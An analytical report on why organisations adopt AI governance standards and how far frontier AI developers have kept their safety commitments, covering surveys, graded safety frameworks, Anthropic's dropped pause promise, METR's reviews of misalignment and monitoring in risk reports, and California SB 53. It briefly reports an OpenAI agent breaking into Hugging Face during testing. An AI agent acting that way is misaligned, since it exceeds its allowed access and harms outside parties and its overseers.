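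A measure that is easy to collect can also distract from the worst danger. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, killing 11 people, managers were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Falls and crushed fingers are common enough to track by counting injuries, but blowouts are so rare that a rig can have a perfect record until the day one happens. The precautions that prevent blowouts also have little to do with those that prevent falls.

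An inspector can better judge how people would handle a rare hazard by testing their response to a simulated one, as INPO does with control-room crews. This costs more than looking for a tank or a document, and the inspector needs enough expertise to recognise a poor response. Outsiders also have to trust the inspector's judgement, because the public can't confirm that a nuclear plant deserved its grade the way anyone who boards a tanker can confirm that it has separate tanks.

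## Surveys and experiments with practitioners

AI standards are too new to have a public record of conduct like the one American chemical plants have had since 1987, so most of the evidence so far on why organisations adopt them comes from asking the people who would have to apply them.

Two standards come up most often in these surveys. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes how an organisation can find, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. It is free, and NIST doesn't certify organisations against it. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, was also published in 2023, and outside auditors do certify organisations against it.

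### How many organisations use the two standards

There is no register of organisations that follow the NIST framework. Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but it isn't among the 16 standards in Global STD's breakdown of ISO's certificate count for 2024. Certification also began before ISO (2025) published its requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had announced its certificate eight months earlier, in November 2024. That certificate covered four named services, including Amazon Transcribe, so even a full list of certified companies wouldn't show how much of their AI the standard covers.

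Surveys only partly fill the gap, because they tend to ask about something looser than following a standard. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), whose team ran the survey with McKinsey, reports that 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named the NIST framework as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI. A company could truthfully have named either document after borrowing only one idea from it.

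Gradient Flow (2025), a technology newsletter, asked which rules and standards were familiar to development teams. It gathered 351 responses between February and May 2025 through its own newsletter, its sponsor's newsletter, industry partners and online advertising, and kept the 316 from organisations with an interest in generative AI. The NIST framework was the most familiar, at 30%. Among technical leaders, from engineering managers to chief executives, 40% named the NIST framework and 31% named ISO standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. In companies with 500 or fewer employees, familiarity with most of the major standards was only 14%.

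Both surveys put the NIST framework at about a third, but the share of organisations that use it may be lower. The surveys measured influence and training, not use, and people who care about AI governance are more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose only 10% of companies had taught their developers the framework, but those companies were four times as likely as others to respond. For every 40 responses from them there would be 90 from the rest, so 31% of respondents would report the training.

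A survey on privacy suggests that a voluntary NIST framework can become common, at least among specialists. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 45% of privacy professionals used NIST's privacy framework, not far behind the 51% who used the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. ISACA asked about use, so its survey measures uptake better than either of the AI surveys.

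### The reasons organisations give

Respondents to the McKinsey survey named laws as influences more often than voluntary standards. The GDPR had influenced 60% of them and the EU's AI Act 43%, while 12% reported no influence from any regulation or standard. The question offered a list of laws and standards, so the answers can't show how often a customer's demand was the deciding factor.

On a separate question about the effects of responsible AI policies, 36% of respondents cited improved operations, 30% customer trust and 23% a better reputation. People noticed these benefits afterwards, and they may not be the reasons they adopted the policies. Stanford HAI reports that the share citing improved operations rose from 32% to 36% in a year, but more organisations were also in a position to report a benefit, because the share with no such policies fell from 24% to 11%. Among those that had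 policies, the share citing improved operations went from about 42% (32 out of 76) to about 40% (36 out of 89). McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* also gave 42% for companies that had already invested. By the same calculation, customer trust stayed at 34% and reputation fell from about 30% to 26%, though reports of fewer incidents rose from 22% to 28%.

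Advisory firms have a motive to get certified that most companies lack, because they can recover the cost by selling advice on certification. When KPMG Canada (2026) obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the partner in charge of its AI work said the firm had gained experience it could share with clients facing the same questions. The first companies to get certified may therefore be a poor guide to whether a hospital or a retailer would find certification worthwhile.

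In a survey reported by CEN-CENELEC, standards users gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adoption, but attributed much of their day-to-day use to regulatory compliance and suppliers' requirements. Statistical studies of adoption point more towards pressure from customers and governments. The difference may be because managers prefer to give respectable reasons. But both kinds of evidence could be right. If every firm cares about quality and safety, those reasons can't explain why some firms adopt a standard and others don't.

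Suppose 100 firms all value quality, and 40 of them have a customer who demands a certificate. Of those 40, 30 get certified, and so do 6 of the other 60. All 36 certified firms could honestly say they did it for quality, but a statistical study would find that a customer's demand raised adoption from 10% to 75%.

### The obstacles they report

The two surveys disagree about the biggest obstacle to putting AI governance into practice:

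| Obstacle | McKinsey | Gradient Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to speed to market | Not on the list | 45% |
| Gaps in knowledge or training | 59% | 33% |
| Lack of budget or resources | 48% | 34% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 41% | Not reported |
| Technical limitations | 38% | Not reported |
| Organisational resistance | 26% | Not reported |
| Lack of executive support | 14% | 33% (technical leaders only) |

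Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from their different lists of answers. Speed to market was the most common obstacle in Gradient Flow's survey, and 56% of technical leaders, who are under the most pressure to deliver, named it. McKinsey's respondents couldn't choose it, and almost none of them picked "other". Anyone relying on McKinsey's list alone would conclude that training is the main remedy and miss the cost of delay, *D* in the earlier adoption sum.

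It is less clear how much governance slows companies down. In the McKinsey survey, 16% of respondents said their responsible AI policies had delayed products, but 19% said the policies had got products to market faster. The companies that expected the longest delays may have avoided adopting such policies in the first place.

Obstacles also vary with company size. Gradient Flow found that 40% of small companies lacked budget, while large ones, with more than 5,000 employees, more often lacked knowledge (42%). Only 36% of small companies had a person or office in charge of AI governance, compared with 62% of large ones. Size matters because large companies can spend more on responsible AI while using a smaller share of their revenue. In the McKinsey survey, 41% of the largest companies, those with revenue of $30 billion or more, planned to spend at least $25 million on it. For a company with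 revenue of $30 billion, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue, while a $1 million programme would take 1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $100 million.

### Policies without anyone to enforce them

Most organisations in these surveys have some kind of AI policy. The share was 89% in McKinsey's survey, 75% in Gradient Flow's and 68% in ISACA's (2026) poll of more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. ISACA's figure combines formal, comprehensive policies (38%) with limited ones (30%), so more than two-fifths of the organisations counted as having a policy had only a limited one.

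The same poll suggests that many organisations haven't settled who would act in an emergency. Fifty-six percent of respondents didn't know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether it had a documented process for shutting one down. Some of these people may work in a department that wouldn't be involved, but most of them work in fields such as audit and security, where one would expect staff to know.

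Clear responsibility is associated with better practice in the McKinsey survey, too. On a four-point scale of maturity in responsible AI, organisations that had made a specialist AI governance role or internal audit and ethics staff responsible for it averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. However, governance is one of the five things the scale measures, so an organisation probably gains points just for having someone in charge. The gap would be more convincing if it also appeared in a measure that excluded governance, such as the number of serious incidents.

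### A simulated test of the NIST framework

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked more closely at authority. They set out to explain why some companies know about the NIST framework but don't adopt it, a gap for which they cite Kolo's 2025 study of mid-sized companies. They ran a role-playing exercise set in a lender, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 playing every role and no human participants. A language model scored the answers in a separate step.

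The model played four people: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. Each had the text of the framework and faced three problems:

- a borderline refusal of credit with a weak justification
- signs that lending differed for a legally protected group
- staff who had drifted into relying on the system too much

The system was a conventional model that scored loan risk in half of the cases and a chatbot-style assistant that helped staff assess applications in the rest. That made 24 combinations, and the researchers generated five answers for each, 120 in all.

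Every answer got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. Marks from the scoring model varied on whether the work would reach someone with the power to act, and whether a decision would come back to the staff who had to carry it out. All 30 of the top executive's answers got full marks for this, as did 19 of the business-line executive's, six of the middle manager's and three of the system owner's. Simons and Broniatowski concluded that the people closest to a system may notice a problem first but lack the authority to fix it.

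The scoring model gave full credit for plausibly reducing risk to only 17 of the 60 answers about the conventional model and 5 of the 60 about the assistant. None of the 20 answers about staff relying too much on the assistant received full credit. A lender can change the threshold on a risk score more easily than it can change how much its staff defer to a chatbot.

This finding on authority is plausible and fits ISACA's results on shutting systems down, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Executives have more authority by definition, so they will almost automatically do better on a score that rewards access to authority. The very small *p*-values show that GPT-5.5 answers differently when it plays different roles, not how often real managers get stuck. Simons and Broniatowski say they weren't trying to predict how real staff would behave. The experiment also had no comparison group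 without the framework, so it can't show whether the framework helped or hindered. The researchers propose repeating it with human subjects or real teams. Such a study could also test whether middle managers use the framework differently when they are given the power to pause a system.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

An earlier experiment did use people and had a control group. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code changes what developers say they would do.

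The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course, who earned extra credit. They also paid a survey company $4,000 to find American developers with at least five years' experience, of whom 105 completed the study. All participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others learned that the ACM code was the backbone, and they saw a short version with a link to the full text.

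Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions that developers had posted online. Each dilemma offered two possible actions and "unsure", and participants had to choose "whichever answer best describes the way in which you would act". One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) said they would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%).

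The code may still have an effect. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between 43% and 38% is about 19 percentage points either way, so the results are compatible with the code reducing cheating by as much as 13 points or increasing it by as much as 24. McNamara and colleagues might have detected a smaller effect by pooling all the dilemmas, but they tested them one at a time.

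The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general statement about ethics. The effect might be larger at a company with no stated values. Many participants, including 39 of the 105 professionals, already knew that the code existed, and some may have absorbed its advice years before. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices among people who saw a code, while others found no significant effect.

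The imaginary company also had no one checking whether developers followed the code or punishing those who broke it. The result fits the record of Responsible Care before outside audits, but it can't show what would happen if developers lost promotions for breaking the code. It does weaken the case for treating publishing or circulating a code as a safety measure in itself.

Knowing about a real scandal was linked to a bigger difference in students' choices than a code was. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case after finishing would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. The researchers hadn't assigned this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. The researchers suggest that connecting developers' choices to well-known scandals might work better than a code, which another randomised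 experiment could test.

### Who answers the surveys and who pays for them

Almost all surveys of companies about AI governance are run or supported by organisations that sell something to help with it. Pacific AI, which sells AI governance tools, sponsored Gradient Flow's survey and helped recruit respondents. ISACA announced its poll alongside three new AI credentials. The privacy association IAPP worked on its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) with Credo AI, which sells governance software. The report found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, which could mean anything from holding a first meeting to running a full programme.

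These interests can distort the results in two directions. Readers of a governance newsletter are probably keener on governance than other people, which inflates the figures for uptake. But a company that sells training or software benefits from publicising what its potential customers lack, so announcements tend to emphasise the gaps. Changes between two editions of the same survey are probably more reliable than the percentages in either one, if the organisers recruit respondents the same way each time. For example, ISACA's figure for comprehensive policies rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026.

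Mistakes can also go unnoticed without an outside check. Gradient Flow gives the share of small companies that monitor their deployed AI systems as 9% in its key findings but 29% in its closing section.

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of a survey's methods. Researchers at Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. A recruitment firm found the executives through channels such as LinkedIn, rewarded them for taking part and screened out careless answers. Reuel and colleagues found considerable progress towards responsible AI, but also gaps between what organisations planned and what they did.

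Their sample excluded companies with yearly revenue below $499 million and concentrated on those that had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years, so it left out the companies with the least reason to act. The score for practical safeguards counts only safeguards against risks that the executive considered relevant, and gives each one 100 points if it is fully in place and 0 otherwise. An organisation that recognises one risk and has every listed safeguard against it therefore scores 100, while one that recognises eight risks and has half of the safeguards against them scores 50, even though the second may be much safer.

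### Ordinary companies and frontier developers

Hardly any of these answers can have come from companies that build frontier models. METR's comparison covered only twelve developers with published safety policies. Even if all twelve had answered McKinsey's survey, they would have made up about 2% of the sample, too little to noticeably affect the averages. More than half of Gradient Flow's respondents said their organisation developed AI, but most of that work was probably adapting models that others had built.

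The obstacles probably differ too. Frontier developers employ many of the people who know most about the risks, so gaps in knowledge can't hold them back as they do a small retailer. The cost of staff and paperwork is also unlikely to stop a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Pressure to release products quickly probably matters at least as much, since a few months' delay can lose a developer its lead.

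Authority is harder to judge from outside. A frontier developer's safety policy may name the person who can stop a release, but staff would know better whether that person could do it under commercial pressure. A useful survey would ask them who could halt a training run, whether anyone had tried, and what happened next. To get candid answers, the researchers would have to protect respondents' identities, which is difficult when only a few people at each company would know the answers.

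## What frontier AI companies have promised and carried out

Until staff can safely answer such questions, the best evidence on frontier developers comes from comparing what they promised in public with what they have published and done since. The same companies agreed to both cheap and expensive measures, some visible to outsiders and some not. Comparing these promises holds the companies constant, much as Mitchell's study of oil tankers held the ships constant.

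### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House about their most powerful generative models. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The government created no way to monitor the promises and no penalty for breaking them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the promises down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where they found evidence. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers before discussing the rest. About half of the final answers were yes, so chance alone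 would have produced agreement about half the time. Many of the questions must have been hard to settle, partly because the promises, such as one to protect children, were vague.

OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Some promises also did far better than others:

| Promise | Average score |
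|---|---|
| Label audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

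The two figures in the last row differ because of Palantir, a data-analysis company. The paper reports an average of 17% if Palantir gets no points for security and 23% if it gets all of them.

The overall labelling score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got most of the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any promise. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the main labelling standard. Like the countries that helped draft ISO 14001, they may have found it easy to adopt a standard they had shaped themselves. Every company also reported what its models can do, which is useful advertising.

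A company can keep a promise without publishing evidence of it, so these scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Only one of the eight promises was to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to hide how it guards its model weights. The low security score may therefore reflect secrecy as well as weak protection. But the low score of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws probably does reflect what companies did, because companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports.

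The scoring could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise had changed a company's behavior, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and includes no companies that refused to sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better, leaving those companies with less to change.

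### Publishing a framework after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. This promise is much easier to check. Four more companies have since joined.

By December 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published a frontier AI safety policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had published narrower documents. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

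The dates suggest that the deadline mattered. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. The other nine companies published later. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Anthropic says its example led the next two companies to publish, but most of the twelve acted only after governments had asked them to and set a date. Some may have signed in Seoul because they were already planning to publish, so the deadline may have mattered less than the dates suggest.

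None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published one. Adding those two to the 20 signatories lowers the share of companies with a published framework from 60% to 55%, and adding every other developer that never signed would lower it further.

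In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They may care more about institutions at home than about a summit organised by Britain and South Korea. Nationality can't be the whole explanation, though, since Mistral is French, Inflection is American and the Technology Innovation Institute is in Abu Dhabi.

### Grading the frameworks

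The twelve frameworks mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. They may still differ in how much they commit a company to. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision, and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "may consider".

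Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, so the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best version of every provision from its rivals. It would score 54%, three times the median, which means other developers have already agreed to much of what the typical framework lacks.

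Stelling and colleagues graded only the text, so a company could score well while ignoring its document, or badly despite having careful staff if the document was thin. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third. Anthropic's grade covers version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

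Companies can rank differently when grades cover more than their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind's (20%) because Meta's is more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which also counts factors such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that also covers more than the frameworks. For the July 2025 edition, outside experts used 33 indicators to grade seven companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed.

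The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a group that includes some of the researchers behind the White House study, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. But the scores don't suggest that voluntary disclosure becomes normal by itself once it begins.

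### Which parts of the frameworks spread

The overall grades hide large differences between requirements. This table shows how many of the twelve companies got at least half marks from Stelling and colleagues for some of them:

| Requirement | Companies |
|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 10 |
| A policy of halting development until safeguards are adequate | 4 |
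| Dangerous capabilities defined clearly in words | 3 |
| Outside audits or reviews | 3 |
| Outsiders repeat the company's capability tests | 1 |
| Outsiders confirm that security is good enough | 0 |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | 0 |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | 0 |

Companies readily wrote down who decides and on what basis, but were much vaguer about what would force a decision. A typical framework promises to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining how much help is meaningful. No framework sets a target such as blocking 99% of attempts to bypass a safeguard.

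Promises about securing model weights varied more than almost anything else. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages of detail, including specific encryption standards. xAI and Naver scored zero, and xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

Outside verification is rare, and weak where it exists. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Responsible Care audits were similarly limited. G42 went furthest by committing to annual external audits of its compliance.

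METR counted eight policies with a clause promising to pause, but when these promises were graded, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got half marks, and no company got more. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily" shut a system down. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise could cease to apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar escape clause. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. If several developers have such a clause, one company's failure to protect a dangerous model allows the others to lower their safeguards too.

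Some requirements disappeared altogether. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, omitted the thresholds.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy consisted largely of if-then promises that tied safeguards to capability thresholds. PC Gamer quotes a line that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement.

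Anthropic (2026) explained the change by reviewing what the policy had achieved. The company had hoped that requiring safeguards before launching a model would make its staff build them faster, and it believes this worked. To meet its own rules, it developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it put stricter safeguards into force at what it considers a reasonable cost. Other developers had copied the idea of having such a policy, and governments had begun to write similar requirements into law.

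Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade everyone else that a danger was real, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models began to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

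Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic expected, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed for future models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

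The announcement didn't list competition as a separate reason, but Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make promises alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Version 3.0 replaces the old promise to act with disclosure requirements. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grade its own progress. Every three to six months, it must also publish a risk report explaining what its models could do and how well its safeguards would contain them. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

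Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now considered developers' safety promises worthless. Other developers had little reason to make such a promise if the one best known for doing so wouldn't keep it.

The argument continued into October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. Calvin also objected that a second document, which the company wrote for regulators, has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed actions that had cost the company money, such as strong biological safeguards and support for California's law. He defended both documents by saying that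 Anthropic needed flexibility.

Even if all of Anthropic's reasons were sincere, the episode shows that a standard is weak when only one company belongs to it. Anthropic removed the promise before reaching the capability levels at which keeping it would have been hardest. A single firm would find it harder to delete a rule that belonged to a club of the kind Potoski and Prakash describe.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

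The risk reports allow more checking than the old promise did. METR reviewed parts of two of them in 2026, with mixed findings. In the first review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that, as the report claimed, Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't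 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The objection to the White House study is that companies may do more than they disclose, but here the undisclosed examples made a safeguard look worse.

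For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had much more non-public data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had changed that threshold since its previous report. The disagreement supports Anthropic's point that thresholds are hard to apply, but it also shows why a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has crossed one.

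The terms of these reviews partly determine how far outsiders should trust them. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

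Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI developers, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Unlike INPO, METR has no regulator backing it.

Still, outside checking has spread further than the frameworks' wording suggests. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Of the four, only Anthropic had received half marks for letting outsiders repeat its capability tests. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

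### Slowing down in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Internal tests had put the model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI's framework commits it to halting further development. This is the clearest example so far of a developer carrying out an if-then promise, although the pause was only partial and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on course for a wide release.

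Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would slow its model development more generally while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily reported that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing the month before, and that this had taken OpenAI by surprise.

Anthropic also slowed some of its training that summer, after dropping its promise to pause, and in November it put off training its next model. A company could therefore slow down without a written commitment, and a commitment alone did not determine how far it would go. Some of these decisions followed alarming incidents, just as the chemical and nuclear industries' schemes followed disasters, and fear of another incident may have mattered more than any policy.

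Outsiders still rely largely on the companies' word for all of this. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing such commitments, because developers don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove.

### Cost, competition, culture or verifiability

Cost explains part of this record. Publishing a framework takes a few people a few months, while protecting model weights from a hostile state may be beyond any company's means. Companies also did best where their existing business had already paid for the work. Amazon, whose cloud division sells encryption, made the most detailed security promises. But cost can't explain why no company promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference, since that would take almost no money or staff.

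Competition better explains why promises to pause are weak. Pausing has the largest cost of delay of any requirement (*D* in the earlier adoption sum), and Anthropic cited its rivals when it gave up its promise. A company has a motive to blame competitors for a decision that also helps its own sales, so Anthropic's account isn't enough evidence by itself. The clauses that let a company match a rival's weaker safeguards are stronger evidence, because companies wrote them before they had a decision to defend.

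Companies can resist competitive pressure, however. Around the time of Anthropic's decision, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. Within nine months, OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down somewhat, while their rivals remained free to carry on.

Company culture might explain why the same companies rank near the top of both the White House study and SaferAI's grading. The eight companies covered by both rank in nearly the same order in each, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). But both studies give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, and the leaders in both are among the biggest or best-funded developers. Culture also doesn't explain why one company can be strong on some requirements and weak on others. Anthropic scored 90% for protecting staff who report breaches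 of its policy, but only 10% for having a standing committee to advise its executives on risk.

Frontier AI companies have done more to carry out the promises that outsiders can easily check. Most of the companies that promised to publish a safety framework did so, which anyone can confirm. They have shown little on the security of their model weights, which is hard for outsiders to see. So far this matches Mitchell's findings on oil tankers.

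But the requirements that are easiest to check, such as numerical targets for safeguards, are missing from every framework. Treaties told shipowners which rules to follow, whereas AI developers write their own, and a precise promise makes it easier to prove that they have broken it. A company that expects to need flexibility will prefer to publish a vague document. This explanation is tentative because there are only twelve frameworks to compare, but unlike the others, it accounts for why companies left out even easy promises that wouldn't have slowed them down, if those promises would have made it easier for an outsider to prove them wrong.

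## Laws, buyers, insurers and industry bodies behind frontier AI frameworks

Frontier AI developers avoided precise promises when they wrote their own safety frameworks. A legislature, buyer or insurer could demand more of them, or penalize them for breaking promises they have made. As of early December 2026, legislatures have done most of this. Buyers and insurers have barely used their power, and the industry is still setting up its own bodies.

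### California's Senate Bill 53

In September 2025 California became the first American state to pass a law aimed specifically at frontier AI. Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The law's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

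The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, third-party assessment and the security of model weights. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year and publicly justify any important change within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

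Several of the largest developers had already published frameworks, so the bigger change for them was that SB 53 requires them to follow what they publish. Websites could ignore Do Not Track, but a similar legal duty prevents them from ignoring Global Privacy Control in California. However, California's privacy rules define what a website must do when it receives the signal, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework requires. Developers now have an extra reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the state can enforce a precise promise more easily. They can also weaken their frameworks later if they publish their reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when SB 53 was already in force.

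The penalty is small for companies of this size. Suppose following its framework would delay a developer's model by a month and cost it $50 million in sales. If ignoring the framework counts as one violation, the developer would save $49 million even if it were certain to be caught and fined the $1 million maximum. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the developer would have come out ahead under the original figure too. The bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

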